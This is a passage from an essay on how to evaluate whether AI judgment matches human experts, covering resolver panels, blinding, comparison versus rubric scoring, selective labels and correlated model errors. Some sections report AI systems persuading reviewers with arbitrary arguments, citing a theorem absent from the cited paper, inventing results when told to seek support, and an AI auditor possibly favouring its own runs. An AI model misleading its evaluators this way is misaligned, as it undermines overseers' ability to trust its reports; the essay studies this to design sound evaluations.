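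Maverick's odd ranking of Gemini 3.1 Pro below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the problem. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Google stopped tuning its models for teaching, but Maverick may have been biased toward the older model's answers. They trust the broad pattern more than the order of closely ranked models, which seems right. A few hundred new comparisons by the professors would have tested both explanations.

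### Votes and discussion

A panel also needs a way to turn several opinions into one verdict. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, compared the main options at Google. Two separate panels of three radiologists read the same 1,100 chest X-rays. Each radiologist first read the X-rays alone, then discussed disagreements anonymously online with the rest of their panel.

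Nobody knew what was really wrong with the patients, so Duggan and colleagues measured how well the panels' conclusions agreed. These are the figures for Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Finding | One reader from each panel | Majority votes | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
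| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Majority votes were more consistent than single readers for every finding. Discussion raised agreement most for fluid in the lungs, although agreement there stayed low, and second most for fractures, where radiologists who had overlooked a broken rib usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. Discussion did little for some other findings, where the radiologists had seen the same thing but disagreed about what it meant.

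Discussion also made the panels look more reliable than they were. It settled 88% of the disagreements inside each panel within two rounds, yet the two panels still often reached different conclusions. In one case of a possible collapsed lung, one panel decided after discussion that the lung had collapsed, and the other decided that it hadn't. A hospital that sees three doctors agree after a discussion can't assume that three other doctors would agree with them. It should record each doctor's vote before the discussion and have a second panel repeat some of the cases.

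### Asking a panel to compare or to score

For a yes-or-no decision, the panel doesn't need to see either answer, which removes every cue about authorship. It can read the patient's file and decide whether the patient should have come in that day, and the hospital can then check who had said the same. Longer work, such as a care plan or a legal memo, is harder because the panel has to read what the AI and the expert wrote. It can score each against a checklist, or *rubric*, or compare the two and pick the better one.

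Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *JudgmentBench*, with 51 practising lawyers and 30 tasks typical of large law firms. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three intended levels of quality by telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate in areas such as precision and depth. Each lawyer used only one method per task.

The comparisons recovered the intended order far better than the rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A panel would get roughly 0.908 by ordering all three answers correctly on 24 or 25 of the 30 tasks and swapping two neighbouring answers on the rest. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, against 4.7 for a rubric score.

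A hospital with a small panel shouldn't expect to reach 0.908, because that figure pools the judgments of about 17 lawyers per task. A single comparison matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and a pair of rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time. If the lawyers' errors were independent and every comparison equally hard, a majority of three would be right 74% of the time and a majority of 17 would be right 93%.

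Length probably explains much of the advantage too, since the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues brought lawyers back to judge 300 pairs in which they had reversed which answer was longer, and estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the above-chance preference for better answers. If that share holds for all the comparisons, the remaining preference would be about 6 points above chance instead of 17. Longer legal work may often be better because it covers more, so the preference for length isn't all error. But a hospital should match the lengths of answers before asking anyone to compare them.

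The result also applies only to the rubrics the lawyers had. On about three-quarters of the criteria, answers of different quality got the same points, which suggests that the criteria were too coarse. A rubric does at least show what was wrong with an answer, whereas a comparison always produces a winner, even when both answers are bad. *SoK* notes that comparisons give no reasons and no fixed standard.

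It is probably best to have the panel first choose which answer it would rather act on, with "neither is acceptable" as an option, and then fill in a short checklist to explain why. Starting with the checklist may narrow what the panel looks for. This exact combination seems to be untested.

### A protocol for the hospital

These examples suggest six steps, each of which prevents a particular error:

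1. **Seal both answers.** The AI and the expert each record a final answer before seeing the other's, which prevents false agreement.

2. **Strip authorship and style cues.** For yes-or-no decisions, the panel gets only the file and the question. For longer answers, the hospital uses one template and similar lengths, and someone checks that the editing hasn't changed the content. This prevents the panel from favouring a side or a writing style. Afterwards, the panel members guess which answers came from the AI. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

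3. **Fix the resolution rule.** Before anyone sees the disputes, the hospital writes down who sits on the panel, how it votes and what counts as a right answer. Otherwise someone could choose the rule that gives the preferred result. The rule has to work in borderline cases. First Proof's referees, for example, had to decide whether an error needed minor or major revisions. The editors told them to call it minor only if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without another review.

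4. **Send all the disputes and a random sample of the agreements.** Reviewing only the disputes leaves shared errors in the answer key. If the panel reviews 200 of the 820 shared answers and finds 5 wrong, there are probably about 20 wrong in total, and both scores should fall by about two points. Mixing the two groups also stops the panel from knowing that a case is in dispute.

5. **Allow "cannot be resolved".** Without this option, guesses become verdicts. Suppose the panel gives the AI 75 disputes and the expert 60, and leaves 45 open. The AI leads by 1.5 points, but depending on how the open cases would have gone, the gap could be anywhere from 3 points in the expert's favour to 6 in the AI's. The hospital should publish that range. It shouldn't count the open cases as ties, as Doctronic's researchers did.

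6. **Publish the panel's own disagreement rate.** A panel that often gets cases wrong makes the AI and the expert look more alike than they are.

This last error is easy to miss because it needs no bias. If a panel is right in a share *r* of the disputes, whichever side is right, then

measured gap = (2*r* − 1) × real gap

Suppose the AI is really three points less accurate than the expert, because it was right in 75 of their disputes and the expert was right in 105. A panel that is right 80% of the time would award 81 disputes to the AI and 99 to the expert. The panel's careless mistakes would shrink the measured gap to 1.8 points, so the AI would pass the hospital's two-point test of convergence in accuracy.

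Readers can use the rate at which two panels disagree to correct the measured gap for the panels' mistakes. If two panels judge the same disputes, each with a 20% error rate, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 68% of the disputes (0.8² + 0.2²). Dividing the measured gap by √(2*a* − 1), where *a* is the panels' rate of agreement, gives the real gap. In this case, a measured gap of 1.8 corresponds to a real gap of 3 (1.8 / 0.6). The correction is too small if the panels tend to make the same mistakes.

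Published medical studies often skip some of these steps. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* tested an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. It assumed the AI and the radiology report were correct whenever they agreed, and sent only their disagreements to reviewers, who could see the AI's output. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* followed the protocol more closely in testing a similar product. Two radiologists, working blind, reviewed the roughly 93 scans that the AI had flagged and a random sample of 107 others, and a third settled their disagreements.

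But when that study calculated accuracy for all 5,042 scans, it counted every unreviewed negative as correct. A sample of 107 is too small to justify this. Even if it had contained no missed clots, the true rate of misses could be as high as 2.8%, or nearly 140 patients, which is more than the AI flagged.

Many studies don't report how much their panels disagreed. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis*, three radiologists judged X-rays without seeing ChatGPT-5's answers or one another's, then agreed on final answers. The researchers called reliability testing "not applicable" because they used the consensus, but they could have calculated agreement from the three separate readings. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only a quarter of 167 datasets for testing eye-imaging AI had three or more graders,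 and about a third didn't report how many they had.

### If the panel is worse than the AI

The main objection to these designs is that the panel may have worse judgment than the AI it is judging. Given enough cases, such a panel will still find the better judge if its mistakes are random and it is right in more than half of the disputes. According to the formula, these mistakes shrink the gap between the AI's score and the humans' score but don't reverse it.

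People can also recognise work that they couldn't have produced. ProofCouncil solved one problem in First Proof's second batch by a different route from the mathematicians who set it, and proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its solution essentially flawless. The law professors likewise preferred the AIs' answers to those of their own profession.

The objection is much stronger when the panel shares the expert's mistakes. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and the AI 99%, with independent errors. They disagree on 108 of 1,000 decisions, and the AI is right in 99 of those. Suppose also that the panel trained in the same places as the expert and repeats half of the expert's mistakes. It then sides with the expert in about 50 of those 99 disputes, and in eight of the nine where the expert is right. The expert wins 58 disputes to the AI's 50, even though the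 AI makes a tenth as many mistakes.

As AI improves, more of the remaining disputes will be cases that the whole profession gets wrong, so the panel will more often share the original expert's mistake. The hospital can check for this by slipping old disputes with known outcomes into the panel's cases. A panel that gets most of those wrong shouldn't settle the others. The hospital can also give the panel more time and information than the original expert had, or recruit members who trained elsewhere.

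Giving the verdict to the AI instead wouldn't solve the problem. The hospital would have to justify it by showing that the AI is right more often than the panel, which again requires a third resolver. Old cases with known outcomes could show this, but only for similar disputes.

### Evidence but not the verdict

An AI that notices something the panel has missed should be able to point it out. A sensible rule is that both the AI and the expert may submit evidence, but someone or something other than the AI gives the verdict. The panel votes once before it sees the evidence and once after, and the hospital publishes both results.

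*Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* used a strict version of this rule for CT scans. Two senior radiologists wrote the answer key without seeing the AI's output, which they looked at only afterwards to study the errors. The AI therefore couldn't influence the key, but if it correctly found something the radiologists had missed, the finding would still be scored as an error. This would be unfair to an AI that is better than the radiologists.

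The rule works best in mathematics, because a proof in Lean doesn't require anyone to trust its author. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a panel to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. The AI could contribute any amount of the evidence because it had no influence over the program that checked it.

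People still have two things to check. The first is whether the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about ten earlier results from OpenAI. This is manageable for a single famous conjecture but harder for many problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones.

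The other is whether the proof assumes something it should have proved. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, or add a new axiom. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), which describes a contest for AI-assisted proofs, counted submissions as only partial if they used either one to bring in known theorems. A computer can list a proof's assumptions quickly. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, rechecking one small proof and listing its axioms took 50 seconds.

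Most of the hospital's disputes can't be settled by a proof checker like Lean. If the AI's evidence is an argument that a patient could safely have waited, the panel has to decide whether to believe it. In Anthropic's trial, an agent whose opinions came from a coin flip persuaded trained analysts most of the time. If the panel is just as easy to persuade, the AI would in effect decide the verdict, even though only people vote.

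Experts can find it hard to see where an AI's argument fails. Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI solutions often worked through the routine parts of a proof in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. One solution relied on a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The paper didn't contain the theorem, which was almost exactly what the AI had to prove. All three referees noticed, but they were specialists with time to look. A doctor reviewing dozens of triage disputes might not check a citation that sounds right.

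The hospital can reduce this risk by accepting only evidence that the panel can check without relying on the AI, such as a blood test result from the patient's file or a guideline passage with a link to the original. This rule would exclude the AI's view that the overall picture is reassuring. Some good arguments would be excluded as a result, since weighing the overall picture is a large part of clinical judgment.

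The hospital can also measure how easily the panel is misled by having the AI argue for the right answer in half of a set of old cases with known outcomes, and for the wrong answer in the other half. Suppose the panel is right in 60% of these cases without the AI's arguments, 75% when the AI argues for the right answer and 40% when it argues for the wrong one. The arguments then help only if the AI is right in more than 57% of disputes, and the hospital doesn't know whether it is, because it relies on the panel to determine that. If the panel's accuracy instead rises when the AI argues for the right answer and stays at 60% when it argues for the wrong one, the hospital can let the AI argue its case however often it is wrong.

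## Judgment calls that no event or check will settle

A panel that may answer "cannot be resolved" will give that answer often for some decisions. There are three common reasons why a verdict may never come:

- Nobody tried the rejected option. The hospital hires one of two applicants for a post and never finds out how the other would have done.
- The outcome is too far off. A research programme to prevent dementia might take 25 years to show whether it worked.
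- The choice turns on values. The AI and a doctor agree that a patient has a 3% chance of a heart attack, but disagree about whether 3% justifies a same-day visit.

### The option nobody tried

Past decisions can determine which outcomes anyone is able to observe, a problem statisticians call *selective labels*. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls helping a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. Where the AI would have decided differently from a loan officer, the company could check repayment only if the officer had approved the loan, since a refused applicant had no loan to repay. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the problem is pervasive, especially where decisions screen people in or out.

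In hiring, the score can depend on who makes the decision. Suppose the hospital's manager would hire ten applicants whom the AI would reject, and the AI would hire ten others whom the manager would reject. Six of each ten would do well in the job, so the manager and the AI are equally good judges, each right about 10 of the 20. But if the manager decides, only the manager's ten start work, so only they can be scored. Six of them do well, and the manager beats the AI by 6 to 4. If the AI decides, it wins by 6 to 4. If only four of each ten would do well, whoever chose would lose by 6 to 4.

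The hospital could try to estimate how the rejected applicants would have done by looking at similar people it hired. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains why this can fail. Outcomes are known only for people an expert picked, so if the manager never hires anyone without a nursing degree, there is nobody similar to look at. The manager may also know something that isn't in the file, such as how an interview went. In that case, the data give a range rather than a single answer, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes.

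Where both options are acceptable, choosing between them at random is a better remedy. The hospital can do this with job applicants, but not with patients who have chest pain. Suppose the AI would interview 40 applicants whom the manager would turn away. The hospital interviews 20 of them, chosen at random, and finds 12 worth hiring. The AI is therefore right about roughly 60% of such applicants, although with only 20 interviews the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

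Where a person has to make every decision, researchers can still randomise whether that person sees the advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this for bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. A formula based on age and criminal history recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the judge saw the recommendation in randomly selected cases. This design gives a point estimate of how much the advice changed the judge's accuracy in predicting who would miss court or commit a crime if released. The advice did not significantly change that accuracy.

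The trial can only bound how well the formula would have done alone. In the 943 cases without advice, the judge and the formula disagreed on 284. In 195 of those, the judge released someone for whom the formula recommended bail, so the outcome is known. In the other 89, the judge set bail for someone the formula would have released, so nobody knows what that person would have done. But if at least 73% of the 195 stayed out of trouble, the judge beats the formula even if the formula was right about all 89.

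Ben-Michael and colleagues got tighter bounds by combining the cases with and without advice. They found that the formula alone would have been significantly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime. A language model of the time also did worse than the judge. They could reach these conclusions about the formula partly because it was usually harsher than the judge. An AI that recommended releasing many more people than the judge did would be much harder to evaluate, because most of its disagreements with the judge would be about people the judge detained, and no one can observe what those people would have done if released.

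### Conditional and causal questions

An evaluator can also ask for a *conditional forecast*, the probability of an outcome if something else happens. These forecasts are easy to misread. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of forecasting COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying.

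Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. A severe wave and a mild wave are equally likely, and the government imposes a mandate in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. These are the chances of a high death toll:

| Wave | With a mandate | Without a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 90% |
| Mild | 10% | 20% |
| Average over the waves in which each happens | 66% | 34% |

The mandate lowers the risk by 10 points in either wave, yet the correct conditional forecast is 32 points higher with a mandate than without one. This is because the conditional forecast also reflects what we would infer about the world from the fact that a mandate was imposed, while the causal question is only about the mandate's effect. If a coin flip decides whether to impose the mandate, the conditional and causal answers are the same, which is another reason to randomise. Otherwise a forecaster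 has to work through the other factors one by one. Alexander points out that an AI could forecast a thousand combinations of ten such factors, which would be absurd to ask of a person. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works.

AI seems to be weaker on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year ago and found that AIs did significantly worse, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional question was. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters and declined to guess how it compared with the average smart person. A new benchmark is due within months.

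Research on hypothetical reasoning in general is consistent with this, though much of it is on older models. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), reasoning models such as o4-mini predicted almost perfectly what a program would do after a change, but got fewer than half right when they first had to work out from the program's output what had happened inside it. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) cites evidence that models often revert to real-world facts when a hypothetical premise contradicts them.

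The institute addresses the untried-option problem by using a world it can replay. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) had models forecast games of Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. They stopped a game at turn 60, gave the forecaster a written report, and asked about turns 90 to 270, for instance whether a civilisation would have more than 25 cities. For a causal question, they copied the saved game, changed one thing and played on. One change turned a civilisation's government into a republic, and another added 500 gold to its treasury. Both branches have an outcome, so the researchers can score a forecast for either.

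Nine models from 2025 all forecast the altered games better when they knew about the change, with average gains of 0.013 to 0.062. In a separate check, however, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added an "if" clause that changed nothing. Its score worsened to 0.360 when the clause described the switch to a republic, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The model was clearly reacting to the change and not just to the word "if", but it may have reasoned badly about the effects, or the altered games may have been harder to predict.

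Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations, and the tests can't yet be used to compare AI with people. Ten volunteers tried 24 questions, and their combined forecasts were no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, unlike real competitors and patients. The game could still show how much less accurate a model is on causal questions than on ordinary ones, and Alexander sees no obvious reason why that gap would be different in the real world.

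### Scoring judges without an answer key

Replaying a game doesn't help with the dementia programme, whose real outcome is 25 years away. Experts can look for earlier events that would help predict that outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute had experts do this for AI risk, using what it calls conditional trees. Others have tried to score the judges now, using only their answers and their predictions of each other's answers.

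The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a guess at how many others will give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the formula as

score = log(actual share of the answer / average predicted share)

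where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose the hospital asks 100 doctors whether to fund the dementia programme, and 40 say yes. Those 40 predict on average that half of their colleagues will agree with them. The 60 who say no predict that only a quarter will say yes. If everyone in each group makes the same prediction, the scores are:

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
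|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | 40% | 33% | +0.19 |
| Don't fund | 60% | 64% | −0.06 |

The minority answer wins because it was more common than people predicted on average. The method works because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A doctor who favours the programme expects more support for it than opponents do, so they expect "fund" to beat the average prediction. An opponent expects the same of "don't fund". Each therefore does best, on average, by answering honestly.

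The incentive seems to work in practice. Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, 24 of which didn't exist. People who could win money for a high truth-serum score claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items and about as many of the real ones. But honest people can be wrong, and if the whole profession sincerely overrates a line of dementia research, the truth serum gives the doctors no reason to say otherwise. The theory also assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and update them correctly, and Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet those conditions.

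*Reciprocal scoring* is simpler. Karger and colleagues recruit forecasters with good track records, split them into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other team to be careful and well informed does best by trying to work out the truth.

The researchers first tested the method, reciprocal scoring, on questions whose answers would later be known. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group was told that the most accurate forecasters would win $100. The reciprocal-scoring group was told that the prize would go to those whose forecasts were closest to a superforecaster panel's. A third group would get prizes at random. Compared with the random-prize group's average error, the median error was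 0.53 standard deviations lower in the accuracy group, 0.52 lower in the reciprocal-scoring group and 0.34 lower in the random-prize group itself.

Reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse on a second measure, which used the whole range that people forecast. The result also doesn't prove that the methods are equal, because the 90% interval for the difference in mean error extends to a disadvantage of about 0.17 for reciprocal scoring, nearly as large as the 0.18 improvement from rewarding accuracy at all. And the participants were trying to match superforecasters who were themselves competing on accuracy, so the answers were still partly tied to reality.

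The second test had no such benchmark. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many US deaths 13 COVID-19 policies would prevent, from closing universities to a vaccine prize. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83). Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave less support to the forecasters' top-rated policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

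Their forecasts of total deaths are better evidence of whether agreement indicates accuracy. Across both teams, the median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in just the first nine months of 2021. Reciprocal scoring did not penalize the forecasters for an error that both teams made.

### When the judges are copies

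The truth serum and reciprocal scoring both need judges who know different things. If every judge is a copy of one AI, they all give the same answer and expect the others to do so too. The actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so the truth serum scores the answer zero whether it is right or wrong. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) states that, in general, an honest answer can earn no more than the information one judge's view adds to another's, which is none if the judges are exact copies.

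Copies do more damage on a mixed panel. Suppose 100 copies of an AI join the 100 doctors, all say "don't fund", and all predict that 70% will say the same. The panel has gained one new opinion, but the result is reversed:

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | 20% | 31% | −0.45 |
| Don't fund | 80% | 67% | +0.18 |

Reciprocal scoring fails for a different reason. Each forecast is the truth plus an error, and part of that error may be the same for both forecasters. When the organiser subtracts one forecast from the other, the shared part cancels out. If the errors average zero, are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, then

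expected squared gap = 2(1 − ρ) × expected squared error

When two answers have independent errors, the squared gap between them is twice the squared error, so a small gap is good evidence of accuracy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at about 0.91, which would make the squared gap less than a fifth of the squared error. For two different models the correlation was 0.59, which would make the squared gap about four-fifths of the squared error.

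An organiser could measure ρ on questions with known answers and correct for it, but this works badly for near-copies because a small error in ρ changes the correction a lot. If the measured correlation is 0.91, the organiser would multiply the squared gap by 5.6 to estimate the squared error. If the true correlation is 0.95, the multiplier should be 10.

Larger models also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The difference is probably exaggerated, because an event nobody could have foreseen pushes everyone's error in the same direction, and the human figures come from other research. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A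 majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

Using models from different developers may help less as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. The study of small models couldn't distinguish models of the same family from any others. The hospital should therefore count all copies of a model as one judge, and shouldn't count a second model as fully independent until the hospital has compared the two models' errors on cases with known outcomes.

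### Sound analyses that reach different answers

Sometimes even a judge with all the available evidence can't say which answer is right. When 29 teams of researchers analysed the same data to see whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin, 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 didn't. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with AI, using the referee data and two other datasets, one from a trial of AI coding tools and one on television news and political views. Four models worked alone from the raw data to a conclusion. The researchers fixed in advance which quantity to estimate, so the AI analysts couldn't disagree simply because they were measuring different things.

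They also varied the instructions. Some prompts were neutral, some called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, and some told the model to look for supporting evidence. The strongest prompt told it to try many analyses until one supported the hypothesis. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with this prompt than with the sceptical one. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had only a modest effect. The choice of model also mattered, sometimes a great deal.

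An AI auditor read the records of all 4,946 runs and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results. It rejected more than half of the runs in which the model had been looking for support, and about 22% of the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences but didn't remove them. On the television question, even the direction of the effect differed among the approved analyses.

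The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own runs and between 26% and 48% of the runs from each of the other three models. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, or it may have favoured work that looked like its own. The rejection rates are consistent with both explanations, so "approved" means only that one model found no serious fault.

When Bertran and colleagues gave the AI analysts the documented method of one of the original football teams, the results clustered around that team's estimate. Much of the spread elsewhere came from choices the instructions had left open. A hospital can turn some judgment calls into questions with an answer by fixing such choices in advance, but someone still has to judge which choices to fix.

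### Whether "right" applies

When two judges disagree about whether the rejected applicant would have done well, or whether the dementia programme will work, one of them is right, even if nobody can tell which. The question of whether referees are biased also has a right answer, but the data don't show which sound analysis comes closest to it.

The patient with a 3% chance of a heart attack is different. If a missed heart attack is *c* times as bad as a needless visit, the patient should come in whenever the risk is above

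1 / (1 + *c*)

An AI that puts *c* at 20 sets the threshold at 4.8% and tells the patient to wait. A doctor who puts it at 50 sets the threshold at 2.0% and calls the patient in. They have the same facts and have both reasoned correctly. The hospital can check the 3% against what happens to similar patients, but no outcome will show which value of *c* is correct, so the decision can be called right only after someone has chosen *c*.

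The choice of *c* also determines who is harmed by mistakes. In D'Amour's example, the lender loses money on a bad loan, while the applicant is harmed by a wrongful refusal. At the hospital, a lower threshold takes up staff time and a higher one puts patients at risk, so neither the AI nor the doctor should set it alone. An evaluator who scores only the risk estimate and then declares that the AI makes good decisions has skipped the choice of threshold. *Judging facts, judging norms* criticises a similar shortcut in courts, which use predictions of reoffending to decide bail and sentencing.

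### What can still be scored

The hospital can test the AI's consistency without knowing the right answers. It can submit the same file twice, change a detail that shouldn't matter, or describe the proposed decision hopefully in one version and sceptically in the other. The limit for two judges who disagree also applies here. If the AI gives different answers to 10% of repeated yes-or-no questions, its average accuracy can't exceed 95%. Its probabilities must also be consistent. If it gives a programme a 30% chance of success with a new director and 40% with the current one, the overall chance can't be 50%. These checks can find bad judges, but passing them doesn't make a judge good, since one who rejects every applicant is perfectly consistent.

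The reasons given for a decision often include claims that someone can check. If the AI prefers one applicant because of ten years' experience in intensive care, the hospital can check the CV. The hospital can then remove that experience from the file and see whether the AI's preference changes. If it doesn't, the stated reason didn't decide the AI's choice.

A panel can also record which options each judge considered. A judge who never noticed that a patient could have a blood test at a local clinic has missed something, whatever the right decision was. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' views of which questions are informative, which explanations are insightful and which measures would most reduce a risk. Such scores are useful for human forecasters, but they have the same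 weakness as reciprocal scoring if the forecasters are copies of one another.

### Leaving these calls out

One view is that claims about AI and human accuracy converging should exclude every call that nobody can settle, because a call without a verdict can't be scored as right or wrong. If the hospital used a panel's preferences in place of the missing verdicts, part of the accuracy score would measure agreement with the panel. On value questions, whichever judge shared the panel's values would also score higher.

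The opposing view is that the calls left out are the ones people most need help with. Karger and colleagues describe a "rigor-relevance gap" in forecasting tournaments, which can score predictions of a pandemic's death toll but not advice on how a government should respond. They warn that publishing scores on the easy questions can mislead a policy debate.

The accuracy score should leave these calls out, because including them would change what it measures. But any claim based on the score must then be limited to the calls it includes. If the manager decides whom to hire, the hospital can compare the AI and the manager only on people the manager wanted. The AI could match the manager on all of them and still be far better, or far worse, at spotting good applicants whom the manager turns away. The score doesn't measure that ability, which may be the main reason the hospital wanted an AI's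 opinion.

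## Reporting results by function instead of one overall score

An accuracy score may combine very different kinds of work, even when it includes only the calls that someone can settle. The hospital's log mixes triage, hiring and choosing experiments, and its triage decisions range from sore throats to chest pain. Two judges can get the same score on such a log while being good at different things.

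### What an average hides

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 decisions are routine and 100 are critical, meaning that a mistake could seriously harm someone. The AI and the expert each answer all of them:

| Decisions | AI correct | Expert correct |
|---|---|---|
| 900 routine | 864 (96%) | 837 (93%) |
| 100 critical | 60 (60%) | 85 (85%) |
| All 1,000 | 924 (92.4%) | 922 (92.2%) |

The AI and the expert have nearly the same overall accuracy, with totals 0.2 points apart, but the AI gets 40 critical decisions wrong and the expert gets 15 wrong. The AI therefore makes 25 more critical mistakes than the expert and 27 fewer routine ones. Its mistakes do more total harm if a critical mistake does even 10% more harm than a routine one, and it probably does many times more.

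The near-tie also depends on the caseload. If only 5% of decisions were critical, the AI would lead 94.2% to 92.6%. If 20% were critical, the expert would lead 91.4% to 88.8%. A second hospital with sicker patients would learn little from the first hospital's overall score, but it could apply the two separate rates to its own mix of decisions.

The separate rates also show that if the AI took the routine decisions and the expert took the critical ones, together they would get 949 right, more than either gets alone. This works only if someone can tell in advance which decisions are critical.

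### When the AI and the experts have different caseloads

Organisations often give an AI the simpler work, so comparing its record with the experts' can be even more misleading. Suppose the AI mostly handles triage and the experts mostly make strategic decisions, such as which service to expand:

| Function | AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 95% of 900 | 97% of 100 |
| Strategic | 50% of 100 | 70% of 900 |
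| Overall | 90.5% | 72.7% |

The AI leads by almost 18 points overall, although the experts are better at both functions. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It comes from combining rates without regard to group size and, as *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) explains, involves no logical contradiction. Here, triage is easier for everyone, and it makes up 90% of the AI's work but only 10% of the experts'.

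A related effect, which *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) calls Yule's association paradox, can create a gap in overall scores even when there is no gap within any function. If the AI and the experts were each right on 95% of triage decisions and 60% of strategic decisions, these caseloads would still give the AI an overall score of 91.5% and the experts 63.5%.

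Giving both sides the same cases prevents the reversal. Each function then has the same share of both totals, so

overall lead = sum of (function's share of cases × lead in that function)

If both sides answer the same mix of cases, an AI that trails in every function must also trail overall, because its overall deficit is a weighted average of those deficits. With 500 cases of each kind, the AI would score 72.5% and the experts 83.5%. But a lead in one function can still offset a deficit in another. In the log of routine and critical decisions, both sides answered the same cases, and the AI's overall lead was 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 25, or 0.2 points.

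If the hospital can't give both sides the same cases, it can recalculate their overall scores using the same mix of cases. With 900 triage decisions and 100 strategic ones, the experts would score 94.3% and the AI 90.5%. This assumes that the cases within each function were equally hard for both sides. If the AI got only the easiest triage requests, even its separate triage score would overstate how well it does triage.

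### How little a small function can show

Once the resolver has given its verdicts, only the cases on which the AI and the expert disagreed affect which of them is ahead, so *McNemar's test* excludes the rest. If the two are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be right in a dispute, so the test compares the result with a series of coin tosses.

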